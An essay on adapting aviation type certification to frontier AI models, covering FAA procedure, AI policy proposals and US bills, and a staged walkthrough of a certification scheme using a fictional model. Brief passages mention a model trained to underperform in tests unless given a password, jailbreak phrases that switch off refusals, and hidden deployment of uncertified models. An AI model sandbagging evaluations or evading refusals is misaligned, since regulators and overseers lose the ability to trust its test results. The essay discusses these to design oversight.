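# Whether aviation-style type certification could work for AI models

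## How aircraft type certification works and what its parts would correspond to in AI

Type certification is the procedure by which an aviation regulator approves the design of an aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it. Some AI developers, researchers and legislators want a similar procedure for the most capable AI models, so that no company could release one until a regulator had seen test evidence and agreed to the release. The question is whether the aviation procedure could work for AI models or depends too much on the nature of aircraft.

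This kind of gate is called approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes governing AI this way, defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without explicit approval from a regulator, who decides based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines on this principle, but the proposal takes most of its structure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose procedure involves much more than a final yes-or-no decision.

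### One airliner, from application to service

A manufacturer with a new twin-engine airliner design must follow Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 21). The current text is online as the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. FAA staff work from the agency's manual, *Type Certification* (Order 8110.4C, 2023).

The manufacturer applies with a three-view drawing, some preliminary data and a plan for showing that the design meets the requirements. It can fill in much of the plan later. The design must normally meet the requirements in force on the date of application. An application for an airliner lasts five years. If certification takes longer, the manufacturer has to apply again or move to a later date, and the design must then meet the requirements in force on the new date.

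Next the FAA draws up the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet, including which version of each regulation applies. The manufacturer must agree to it, and after that the FAA does not impose new policy on the project, except to deal with an unsafe feature that it has already made other manufacturers correct.

Most of the list comes from standing rules. One, in Part 25 of the eCFR, the design standards for airliners, covers the loss of an engine during takeoff. A two-engine airplane must still climb at a steady gradient of at least 1.2 percent, or 1.2 metres up for every 100 metres forward, at the end of the takeoff path. It must do so with the critical engine (the one whose failure most harms performance) dead and the other at maximum continuous power. The minimum is 1.5 percent for three-engine airplanes and 1.7 percent for four-engine ones. The rule specifies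 what to measure, under what conditions, and what result passes, so engineers at the manufacturer and the regulator should get the same answer. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether anyone can write a requirement like this for a language model.

When a design has a feature that the standing rules did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that one project, usually after inviting public comment. In the 1980s, for instance, manufacturers began to build the main structure of small airplanes from composite materials, and the FAA covered them with special conditions until it put composite standards into the ordinary rules in 1993. Under Part 21, special conditions must establish a level of safety equivalent to the one in the existing regulations, and the FAA order adds that they should neither raise nor lower it. The FAA therefore handles novelty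 by matching a baseline that decades of rules have already set. A regulator writing the first certification basis for an AI model would have no such baseline, which limits an otherwise promising approach for a field where nearly everything is novel.

Once the list is settled, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a means of compliance for each item: a ground test, a flight test, an analysis, an inspection, or an argument from similarity to something the FAA has approved before. For the climb gradient, the obvious choice is a flight test on one engine, with the results corrected to standard atmospheric conditions. Before an official test, the manufacturer writes a step-by-step procedure with pass and fail criteria, and the FAA approves it. For analysis, the FAA keeps no list of approved computer codes or formulas, because it approves the data and leaves the manufacturer to prove that the data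 are valid.

The airplane under test also has to match the design on paper, because testing one that differs may reveal nothing about the design. The manufacturer inspects every test article in full, FAA inspectors check what they think necessary, and nobody may alter the article between that inspection and the FAA's test without permission.

The manufacturer and the regulator then have separate duties, known in aviation as showing and finding. The manufacturer must show that the design complies with every requirement, tell the FAA how it did so and sign a statement of compliance. The FAA must find, after examining the design and completing its tests and inspections, that the design complies or that other features make up for any shortfall by providing an equivalent level of safety. Under the FAA order, the manufacturer must use its reports to convince the agency of the "overwhelming likelihood"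 that the design meets the requirement. FAA pilots repeat a selection of the manufacturer's flight tests to check the rest. The airplane must also fly for at least 150 hours to test whether everything works reliably, or 300 hours if it has a turbine engine of a type new to certificated aircraft.

Even when an aircraft meets every requirement on the list, the FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe for its category. This finding has no numerical threshold, so certification is less mechanical than the climb example suggests. It ends in a general judgement about safety that rests on hundreds of narrower ones. If the FAA makes all these findings, the applicant is *entitled* to the certificate, in the wording of Part 21 of the eCFR. The agency therefore seems to have little room to refuse a compliant airplane for other reasons, such as the country not needing another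 airliner.

The type certificate covers the design. It includes the type design, the operating limitations and a record of the rules the design met. The type design consists of the drawings, specifications, materials, manufacturing processes and mandatory maintenance limits that define what the FAA approved. The certificate stays in force until the holder surrenders it, the FAA suspends or revokes it, or it reaches any end date the FAA has set.

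To build a certified design in series, the manufacturer also needs a production certificate. For this it must describe a quality system that controls its data, suppliers, processes and inspections, name an accountable manager, and flight-test each airplane it produces. Each airplane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The owner of an airplane built under a production certificate gets one without further proof, though the FAA may still inspect the airplane to check that it conforms to the type design.

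Once aircraft are in service, the manufacturer must report certain failures, including fires caused by a faulty system and engine failures, within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. If the FAA concludes that a design has an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct the condition. If the FAA asks, the certificate holder must submit design changes for approval and then send the details to every operator of the type. A holder that will not or cannot keep the product safe may lose the certificate, which can put the airworthiness certificates of the whole fleet in doubt.

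### Delegation and changes

FAA employees make only some of these findings themselves because, according to the FAA order, heavy workloads limit their involvement to "a small fraction of the whole". They may delegate the rest to designees, private persons or organisations whom the agency authorises to act for it and who often work for the manufacturer. FAA staff keep the special conditions, the findings of equivalent safety and anything they judge critical. They may review a delegated finding or accept it without review, and they are not supposed to tell the manufacturer in advance which they will do. In aviation, too, people disagree about whether a company's employees can judge their employer's design.

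The approval process for a change to an approved design depends on the size of the change. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and the manufacturer can get it approved by a simplified method. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must show again that the parts it affects comply with the requirements. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance more or less from the start, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate. Anyone other than the certificate holder who wants to make a major change needs a supplemental type certificate. The changed-product rule separately determines whether the altered design must meet current requirements or may keep older ones.

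### What an AI developer makes and releases

The AI models in question are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights by pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The developer does not program the resulting abilities by hand and discovers many of them only afterwards. The total amount of arithmetic used in training is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators favor it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable ones at over $100 million in 2024.

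Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data, that changes how an already trained model behaves. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and to make the assistant refuse certain requests. Anyone else who has the model's weights can also fine-tune it, merge it with another model, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each of these changes produces a derivative model.

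Before release, developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do and especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. They also add safeguards, some of which are in the model's weights, such as trained refusals, while others are separate, such as filters that screen requests and answers or rules about which customers get access to what. A developer may then assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case resembles the compliance report in aircraft certification, which the FAA wants to lead in logical order from the requirement, through the evidence, to the claim that the design meets that requirement.

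The public mostly uses models through products such as chat applications and coding assistants. Each product combines the model's weights with standing instructions from the developer, filters, and tools such as web search. The same weights can be used in many products, and a model that is harmless in one may be less so in another that lets it run programs.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can offer the model as a service, keeping the weights on its own computers while users send in requests, which lets it alter or withdraw the model whenever it likes. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone can copy them, run them in private and fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot get the weights back.

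### The counterparts

The table pairs each part of the aviation procedure with its nearest counterpart in AI. "Disputed" means that people disagree about whether the counterpart exists or could serve the same purpose. Disagreement about whether a government should require it does not count.

| Aviation element | Nearest AI counterpart | Is the pairing disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Application and certification plan | Notice to a regulator before a large training run, with a plan of tests | Disputed in part: a compute threshold may catch safe models or miss dangerous ones |
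| Certification basis | A list of requirements that a model must meet before release | Disputed: it is unclear whether anyone can write a list both specific and complete |
| Special conditions | Extra requirements for a new kind of capability | Disputed: no accepted level of safety exists to match |
| Means of compliance | Capability evaluations, attacks on the safeguards, a safety case | Disputed: a test may fail to bring out what the model can do |
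| Showing and finding | The developer submits evidence, and a regulator or independent evaluator judges it | Largely accepted as a division of labour; disputed as to who is competent to judge |
| Delegated finding | Authorised staff at the developer, or an outside evaluator, judge for the regulator | Disputed: independence |
| Type design | The weights, perhaps with the safeguards, instructions and tools around them | Disputed: where the approved thing ends |
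| Type certificate and operating limitations | Permission to release, with conditions of use | Close for a service; disputed for published weights |
| Production certificate | Controls on hosting, updates and the security of the weights | Disputed: copying a file needs no factory |
| Airworthiness certificate for each aircraft | A check that the version in use is the approved one | Close for the weights alone |
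| Minor and major changes | Updates, fine-tuning and other derivative models | Disputed: a small alteration can have large effects |
| Reports and airworthiness directives | Incident reports, and orders to patch, restrict or withdraw a model | Close for a service; disputed for published weights |

*Certified Safe* proposes its own versions of several of these parts, including a certification basis under the same name, a "model deployment card" that states the conditions of legal deployment, and "instructions for continued safety" for the period after release. It also lists major challenges, despite the neat fit these names suggest. They include writing requirements that are comprehensive and demonstrable, devising reliable experiments for each one, and finding something better than a compute threshold. These challenges concern the top rows of the table, and nearly everything lower down depends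 on those rows, because a certificate means little if the list of requirements behind it is wrong.

The counterpart of an aircraft's type design is a model's weights, which specify the model more exactly than drawings specify an airplane. Copies of the weights are identical, as anyone can quickly verify, so most of the work aviation does to make the five-hundredth airplane match the first has no equivalent in AI. However, weights are much harder to reason from than a type design. Part 21 of the eCFR requires the type design to include the dimensions, materials and processes necessary to define the product's structural strength, and from these an engineer can calculate a good deal about how a wing will behave under a load that nobody has yet put on it. No one can work out a model's behaviour from its weights in the same way. Researchers have made some progress on interpreting weights, but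 for most purposes an evaluator still has to run the model and observe what it does. An AI regulator would therefore know exactly which model it had approved, but much less about how that model would behave in conditions outside the tests.

### Three meanings of "licensing"

People who argue about AI regulation often call all of this licensing, and the word hides differences that matter. (Part 21 itself uses "licensing agreement" for something else again, a private contract that lets another company build a certificate holder's design.)

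A type certificate approves a single product design, and the approval applies to that design whoever owns it. The holder can transfer the certificate to another company if it gives notice and, for a transfer abroad, if the governments have an agreement. A manufacturer with ten certified airliners must still have the eleventh certified. The AI equivalent would be a decision on each model before its release.

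Licensing a company means judging the organisation rather than each product. The closest equivalent in this part of aviation law is the production certificate. Before granting one, the FAA examines how the manufacturer runs its quality system and who is responsible for it, and the holder may not transfer the certificate. But it covers only the products the FAA has listed on it, each of which already has an approved design. A general licence for AI developers would go further if it let a company with good enough practices release whatever it built. That would be quicker and would avoid having to write requirements for each model, but a well-run company could release a dangerous model that no outsider had examined.

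Aviation regulators also grant permission before a design is approved. A manufacturer normally needs an experimental certificate before it makes test flights, so that it can collect evidence about a design that has not yet passed. For research and development, the certificate lasts at most three years before renewal. The AI counterpart would be permission for a training run, which *Certified Safe* proposes under the name "training authorization", alongside product approval at the end. The analogy is imperfect, because an experimental certificate covers an airplane that already exists, whereas with a training permit the regulator would decide whether the model is created at all. With no model to test, it would have to judge the developer's plans, its estimates of how capability will grow during training, and its safety and security measures.

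## The case for approving AI models before release

Most supporters of approval regulation want it to apply at release, when there is a finished model to test. They argue that a bad release could cause enormous, irreversible harm, that developers know much more about their models than the public does, and that competition rewards haste. They add that only a few models are powerful enough to need approval, and that publishing facts about a dangerous model does not keep it off the market. Some of these premises would support a reporting duty just as well, so the case for requiring approval depends on the premises taken together.

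### The premises

The evidence that the harm could be large is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its policy summary *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In an essay with the same title, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects biological risks to follow soon and thinks they may be harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. The evidence for these risks is thinner. Mike Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting but concedes that the catastrophic impacts were still theoretical in August 2026.

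The law deals with many harms afterwards, through fines and lawsuits. This works badly when the damage could exceed the company's assets, and a report that arrives after release may also come too late to prevent it. The argument is strongest for models with published weights, which the developer cannot withdraw. For a model offered as a service, supporters have to show that serious harm could happen before the developer noticed and withdrew the model. This is plausible for a model that finds security holes, since an attacker who has learned of a hole still knows about it after the service closes.

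Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". Requiring developers to report on their models would help, but a developer can publish a vague report and release the model anyway. If release requires approval, a vague application fails, so the developer has a reason to produce the evidence that the regulator lacks. Aircraft manufacturers have the same reason to convince the FAA. The regulator must still be able to judge the evidence it receives, and Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.

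Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that spends two extra months on testing may lose two months of sales to a rival that does not. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They would have had less reason to ask if they had felt able to slow their own companies down. Rep. Whitesides cites the statement in support of a bill to monitor self-improving AI. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, annotates a policy framework whose drafters expect competitive pressure to grow as AI speeds up its own development.

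Requiring approval before release would hold every developer the law covers to the same standard, so a careful developer would fall less far behind its competitors. A reporting duty would help careful developers much less, because a company can rush a model and still file a complete report. However, the signatories asked for ways to control the pace of research, which differs from requiring approval before release, and a national requirement might not slow rivals abroad.

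Approving each product is expensive, so requiring approval is practical only if there are few products. Rep. Scott Franklin, in the sponsors' release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), stressed that the bill would cover only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The bill does not require approval, though, and a handful of companies can still release a great many versions. Even if there are few products, supporters need the other premises to show that approval is necessary.

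The last premise most directly distinguishes requiring approval from requiring reports. Under a pure disclosure law, a developer could publish a report that its model makes biological weapons easier to build, then release the model the same day without breaking any rule. Publicity might frighten customers and investors, but Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that lawmakers failed on social media by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. Strictly, I think this premise establishes only that somebody needs the power to stop a release.

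A government could hold that power in reserve and use it only on models that look dangerous. The case for reviewing every model before release depends on the premise that the harm could be irreversible, because a reserve power is only useful if officials notice the danger in time.

### Who has argued for a gate

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early version of this argument in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017). He expected criminal law and private lawsuits to be poor ways of regulating complex algorithms, and proposed a federal agency that would review the most dangerous ones before they reached the market.

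The idea gained ground in Congress in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, told senators that the country needed a licensing regime for AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. These proposals were closer to licensing companies than to certifying each model, although the senators wanted testing before deployment to be one of the conditions for a licence.

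Anthropic was more hesitant. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee the risks but not their exact form or how best to test for them, and feared that early legislation would miss the important ones. It had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that, under a rigid list of requirements, unimportant items can "end up consuming 95% of our compliance efforts" while major risks are missing from the list. For this reason, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Anthropic later supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

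By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here" and disclosure was no longer enough. His essay compares AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and recommends modelling their regulation on agencies like the FAA. Frontier models would have to be tested and audited, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. Amodei welcomed President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued that month, as an incremental step in this direction. He added that AI might later need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials.

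This change of mind addresses only part of the earlier worry. Regulators learned from Mythos Preview what to test for in cybersecurity, but they learned much less about how to test for loss of control, a risk that Amodei says may soon follow.

In a memo for Third Way, Sexton goes further than Amodei. Before each launch, an independent evaluator would have to assess whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Decisions to block or release would be temporary and reversible as far as possible. The evaluator could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, or private auditors licensed by the government. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants it raised to at least $100 million a year.

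The memo also contains an argument that does not depend on the five premises. The US government can already stop a model through executive orders and export controls, and in June 2026 it used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Sexton, a statutory review would replace a veto that has no fixed rules with one based on evidence and equal treatment. That is a good reason for a statute if it also restrains the existing powers. Otherwise the White House could still block a model that had passed the review.

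### What Anthropic proposes

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay, sets out the proposal in more detail. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) and either earns more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained a very large model but fell below both financial thresholds would be exempt. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

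The framework concentrates on four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Covered developers would test for these risks, publish what they found and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic then sets out possible ways to stop unsafe models, under which an agency could act if it identified one of four violations:

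1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with their safeguards active.

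The agency could then seek fines for deploying models without adequately mitigating their risks, or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could require limits on the use of models already in service.

Anthropic also suggests several limits on the agency. Legislators could require it to sue for any remedy, with provisional measures or a fast-tracked case when a catastrophe is imminent. They could allow it to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its remedies in an expedited court review. Anthropic presents all this as a set of options and says governments could begin with a lighter version.

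The most important difference between Anthropic's framework and aircraft certification is who has to make the case. An airliner can't enter airline service until its manufacturer has persuaded the FAA to certify it. Under Anthropic's framework, a model can go on sale unless the agency finds a violation, and the agency may then have to persuade a judge. The two systems should reach the same answer when the evidence is clear, but inconclusive evidence would keep an airliner out of service while allowing a model to be released.

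Suppose a qualified evaluator, with enough time and access, reports that it cannot tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. None of the four violations has occurred, so if legislators adopted the limit on the agency's discretion, the agency could not act even if its own scientists were alarmed. An FAA official who was equally unsure about an airliner would decline to make the finding, and the manufacturer would have to return with better evidence.

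Anthropic's framework answers the complaint that disclosure does not prevent anything, but it fits poorly with the premise that harm could be irreversible, which is a reason to resolve doubts before release. Amodei's comparison with the FAA therefore supports a stronger rule than the one Anthropic drafted, and supporters of mandatory approval before release cannot cite the framework as an example of what they want. Anthropic stopped short of such a rule because, it says, a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. If nobody can reliably show that a frontier model is safe, a strict approval requirement would either block every model or approve models on weak evidence. But that is also a reason to doubt that AI is ready for FAA-style regulation.

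Anthropic's later lobbying widened the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An "imminent" risk is harder to prove than the "significant risk" in the framework. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Shakeel Hashim (2026) judged that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

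Anthropic sells the products that it wants governments to regulate, and critics draw opposite conclusions from that. When the essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Hashim thinks that business interests made the draft bill too weak. Mark Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, observes that regulated companies tend to set standards that they can meet, which fits both suspicions.

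In his essay, Amodei rejects the view, common in the industry, that public worry about AI calls for better marketing. He writes that people worry because the risks are real, and that the head of an AI company has a duty to be open about them. This responds to the charge of marketing through fear, but not to the charge about dominance. The financial thresholds are a better answer to the second charge, because the framework would place no obligations on the smallest rivals.

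### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a narrower plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would forbid anyone to deploy a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer takes part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would also have to hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

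The bill makes testing compulsory and leaves approval for later. The programme would send the developer a formal report on the model's risks, but the bill sets no standard that the model must reach, so a developer could take part, receive a report of serious risks and still release the model. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including certification procedures and licensing requirements.

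The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Andrew Solender, 2026) reported that its sponsors were pressing for a vote in mid-September 2026, while House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against burdensome rules and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Senate negotiators were also discussing a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

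Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require reports and independent audits, and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Sexton objects that it would not require anyone, in government or outside it, to decide before launch whether to block a model.

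Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the new version with two other proposals in early December and found that it still contained no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, though most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

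Of the three, only Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, with licensed private organisations doing the verification. Schiff introduced the bill in December 2026, a month before the current Congress ends. If it doesn't become law by then, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

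## A proposed certification process for AI models, stage by stage

*Certified Safe* is the fullest attempt to adapt the FAA's procedure to AI. Cole Salvador wrote it in August 2024 as a Harvard undergraduate, with funding from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. It describes what a developer would submit at each step and what a regulator would do with it, in enough detail to follow one model through the process and see where the model might get stuck.

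Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, though he thinks another body could run the scheme just as well. The process has five phases: ideation, before training, training, compliance showing and finding, and post-deployment. Each of the first four ends at a gate, which a project passes only after the regulator has accepted or issued certain documents. The last phase lasts as long as the model is in service.

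Suppose a developer wants to build a model called Heron, using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Heron and its test scores are fictional, but the size is realistic. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that Anthropic used about twice as much for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Before training

During ideation, the developer works out a design and talks informally with the regulator about which capabilities it could show to be safe. If the design has novel features, both sides can start researching how to test them. The phase ends with a compute report, which states the total computation the developer plans to use for pretraining and fine-tuning.

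The regulator compares that figure with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a project below it normally leaves the process. The regulator can still call in a model slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual architecture or new abilities. A developer might lie about its plans, but Salvador considers this a minor problem because few data centres can train at this scale and the spending is hard to hide. Heron is five times over the threshold, so it goes on to the second phase.

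At this stage, a review board of independent machine-learning experts, the regulator's senior staff on the project and any consultants the board asks for takes charge. The FAA has similar boards for its larger projects. The board first decides how closely to supervise the developer, based on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and how soon the developer wants to release the model. It can then accept or reject the developer's material at every later gate.

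To get a training authorization, the developer must supply:

- a full specification of the model and its training data, with the planned form of release;
- a timetable showing how much computation each stage of training will use;
- forecasts of the model's capabilities at several points during training;
- safety measures for the training run, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected;
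- proof that the data centres, and anywhere else that will hold the weights, are secure against the attackers such a model would attract.

The forecasts are Salvador's own addition. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can test them like a finished model. They can also predict roughly how the finished model will perform. Scaling laws, which researchers fit to the results of earlier training runs, give the expected loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) for a given amount of computation and data. Developers can then estimate test scores from that loss, based on experience with earlier models. Each forecast includes a range to allow for error. Developers have some reason to forecast accurately, because a forecast that is too high means paying for unnecessary security, and one that is too low risks a pause later.

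The board checks the reasoning behind the forecasts and confirms that the safety and security measures are in place. If it cannot verify the reasoning, it will probably refuse the authorization, and the developer will not be allowed to begin training. Heron's developer passes, and the authorization specifies how much computation the developer may use, in which data centres, and on what timetable.

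Salvador wants a gate this early mainly because a spy could steal the weights before any release review begins, and so get the model without paying to train it. Salvador accepts that a first version of the scheme might cover only release and add this gate later.

### During training

The regulator inspects the training run to see whether its scale, data and safety measures match the authorization, while the developer tests the checkpoints. A result outside the forecast range does not automatically stop training. The developer must revise its later forecasts but need not explain the unexpected result, since nobody may be able to. The developer can restore confidence by making accurate new forecasts or by arguing that the unexpected abilities are harmless.

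If the new forecasts point to a much more capable model, the developer must strengthen its safety and security measures. The board can also pause training, for example if the model matches the best existing ones a third of the way through, or if the board would probably have refused authorization had it seen the new forecasts at the start.

For Heron, the developer has forecast the share of tasks the model will solve on a test of cyberattack skills:

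| Training compute used | Original forecast | Result | Forecast revised at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15–25% | 21% | |
| 50% | 30–40% | 52% | |
| 75% | 40–55% | 66% | 60–75% |
| 100% | 50–65% | 78% | 70–85% |

Halfway through training, Heron solves 52 percent of the tasks, well above the top of its forecast range. The board pauses training for two weeks while the developer improves security at the data centre. The next result falls inside the revised range, so the board has some reason to trust the final forecast.

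Such surprises happen. Anthropic fits a trend line to its own models' scores on a capability index. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was much further ahead, as the post's title suggests. Anthropic withheld details of the advance from the public because they were sensitive, but gave outside reviewers more information. A board with a legal right to such details could judge better than the public whether the next forecast was credible.

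Salvador acknowledges that predictions from loss do not necessarily reveal abilities that have yet to emerge. Heron could match every forecast of its ability to carry out cyberattacks while becoming good at something nobody had thought to test.

While training continues, the regulator and the developer write the certification basis. Salvador wants requirements that are demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, but does not propose a list. The requirements would vary with the planned use, so a model for a company's trusted staff might face fewer rules on bias than a public chatbot. Checkpoint results could also lead to special conditions. For instance, if a model was learning to browse the web by itself, the regulator might require it to obey robots.txt files, in which website owners state which pages automated visitors may open.

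The developer also writes a project-specific certification plan, which lists the tests, procedures and schedule for meeting each requirement. To leave the training phase, it must submit the basis, the plan and the finished model. The regulator checks whether completing the plan successfully would show compliance with the whole basis. If not, the developer must improve the plan before the formal tests begin.

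One item in Heron's certification basis requires the model, with its safeguards on, to refuse at least 99 percent of requests for help with a serious cyberattack, even when users disguise what they want.

### Showing and finding compliance

The developer now runs the tests in the plan, trying to elicit the worst behaviour the model's intended users could get from it. When no single test can establish whether the model meets a requirement, the developer writes a safety case that breaks the requirement into smaller claims. It submits results as they come in so that the regulator can start checking early.

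The regulator gets full access to the model, including the weights, and can repeat any experiment the developer could run. It repeats only a representative sample, since repeating everything would often be impractical. FAA pilots similarly repeat a sample of flight tests, but Salvador suggests keeping the AI sample secret because cheating may be harder to detect with AI. Over the years, the regulator would also build up private tests that no developer had seen.

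Outside evaluators may soon have close to this level of access without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. Unlike these evaluators, a regulator would not need the company's consent.

Heron's developer reports that the model refused 99.3 percent of the harmful requests. The regulator reruns a sample of these requests and gets nearly the same result. It then tries 500 disguised requests from its private collection, and Heron helps with 22 of them. A model that just met the standard would help with about five, so the result can't plausibly be explained by bad luck. Heron refused only 95.6 percent of the requests its developer could not prepare for, so it fails the requirement.

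When the board cannot verify compliance, it may ask for more evidence. If it decides that the model cannot meet the requirement in its current form, the developer can ask to change either the model or its planned use. Fine-tuning Heron to refuse more often could affect its other behaviour, so the developer would have to repeat a large part of the testing. Heron's developer instead drops the public release and applies to sell the model only to vetted security companies, for whom the basis does not include the refusal requirement.

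The same weights can pass certification for one use and fail it for another, much as an airplane's operating limitations restrict how its owner may fly it. This seems a sensible way to handle a partial failure, as long as the developer vets its customers properly and keeps the weights secure.

Once a model has met all the requirements, the board still considers the evidence as a whole. If the board is satisfied, the regulator issues a model deployment card and instructions for continued safety. Any deployment the card does not authorise is illegal. The card may also require outside monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure.

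### After release

The instructions for continued safety require the developer and the regulator to keep testing the model with the latest techniques, because new software built around an old model can make it more capable. The developer must also report incidents, and the regulator inspects its sites. The certificate doesn't need regular renewal, but if the regulator finds violations, it can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

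State laws are already starting to require incident reporting without requiring certification. According to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report an incident, and from the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

The rule for fine-tuning is much looser after release than before. Developers often fine-tune a released model to fix a weakness that users or researchers have found. *Certified Safe* would require them to notify the regulator, which would rerun a sample of evaluations if the change was significant enough. The model would generally stay in service during this testing.

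Suppose a customer discovers a phrase that switches off Heron's refusals. Waiting for full approval would leave the weakness open, while the developer could release a fix quickly without it. But if that fix also made Heron better at writing malicious software, customers might have the altered model before the regulator noticed. An aircraft manufacturer would need approval before making a comparable change to a certified design.

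### The challenges the author concedes

Salvador grades twelve obstacles by how much they threaten the scheme. He calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them.

A developer could deploy a model without permission by getting one model certified and secretly offering another, or by using an uncertified model inside the company. It could also train a model to perform badly in tests unless the tester enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. This continued until an employee defied instructions and told regulators.

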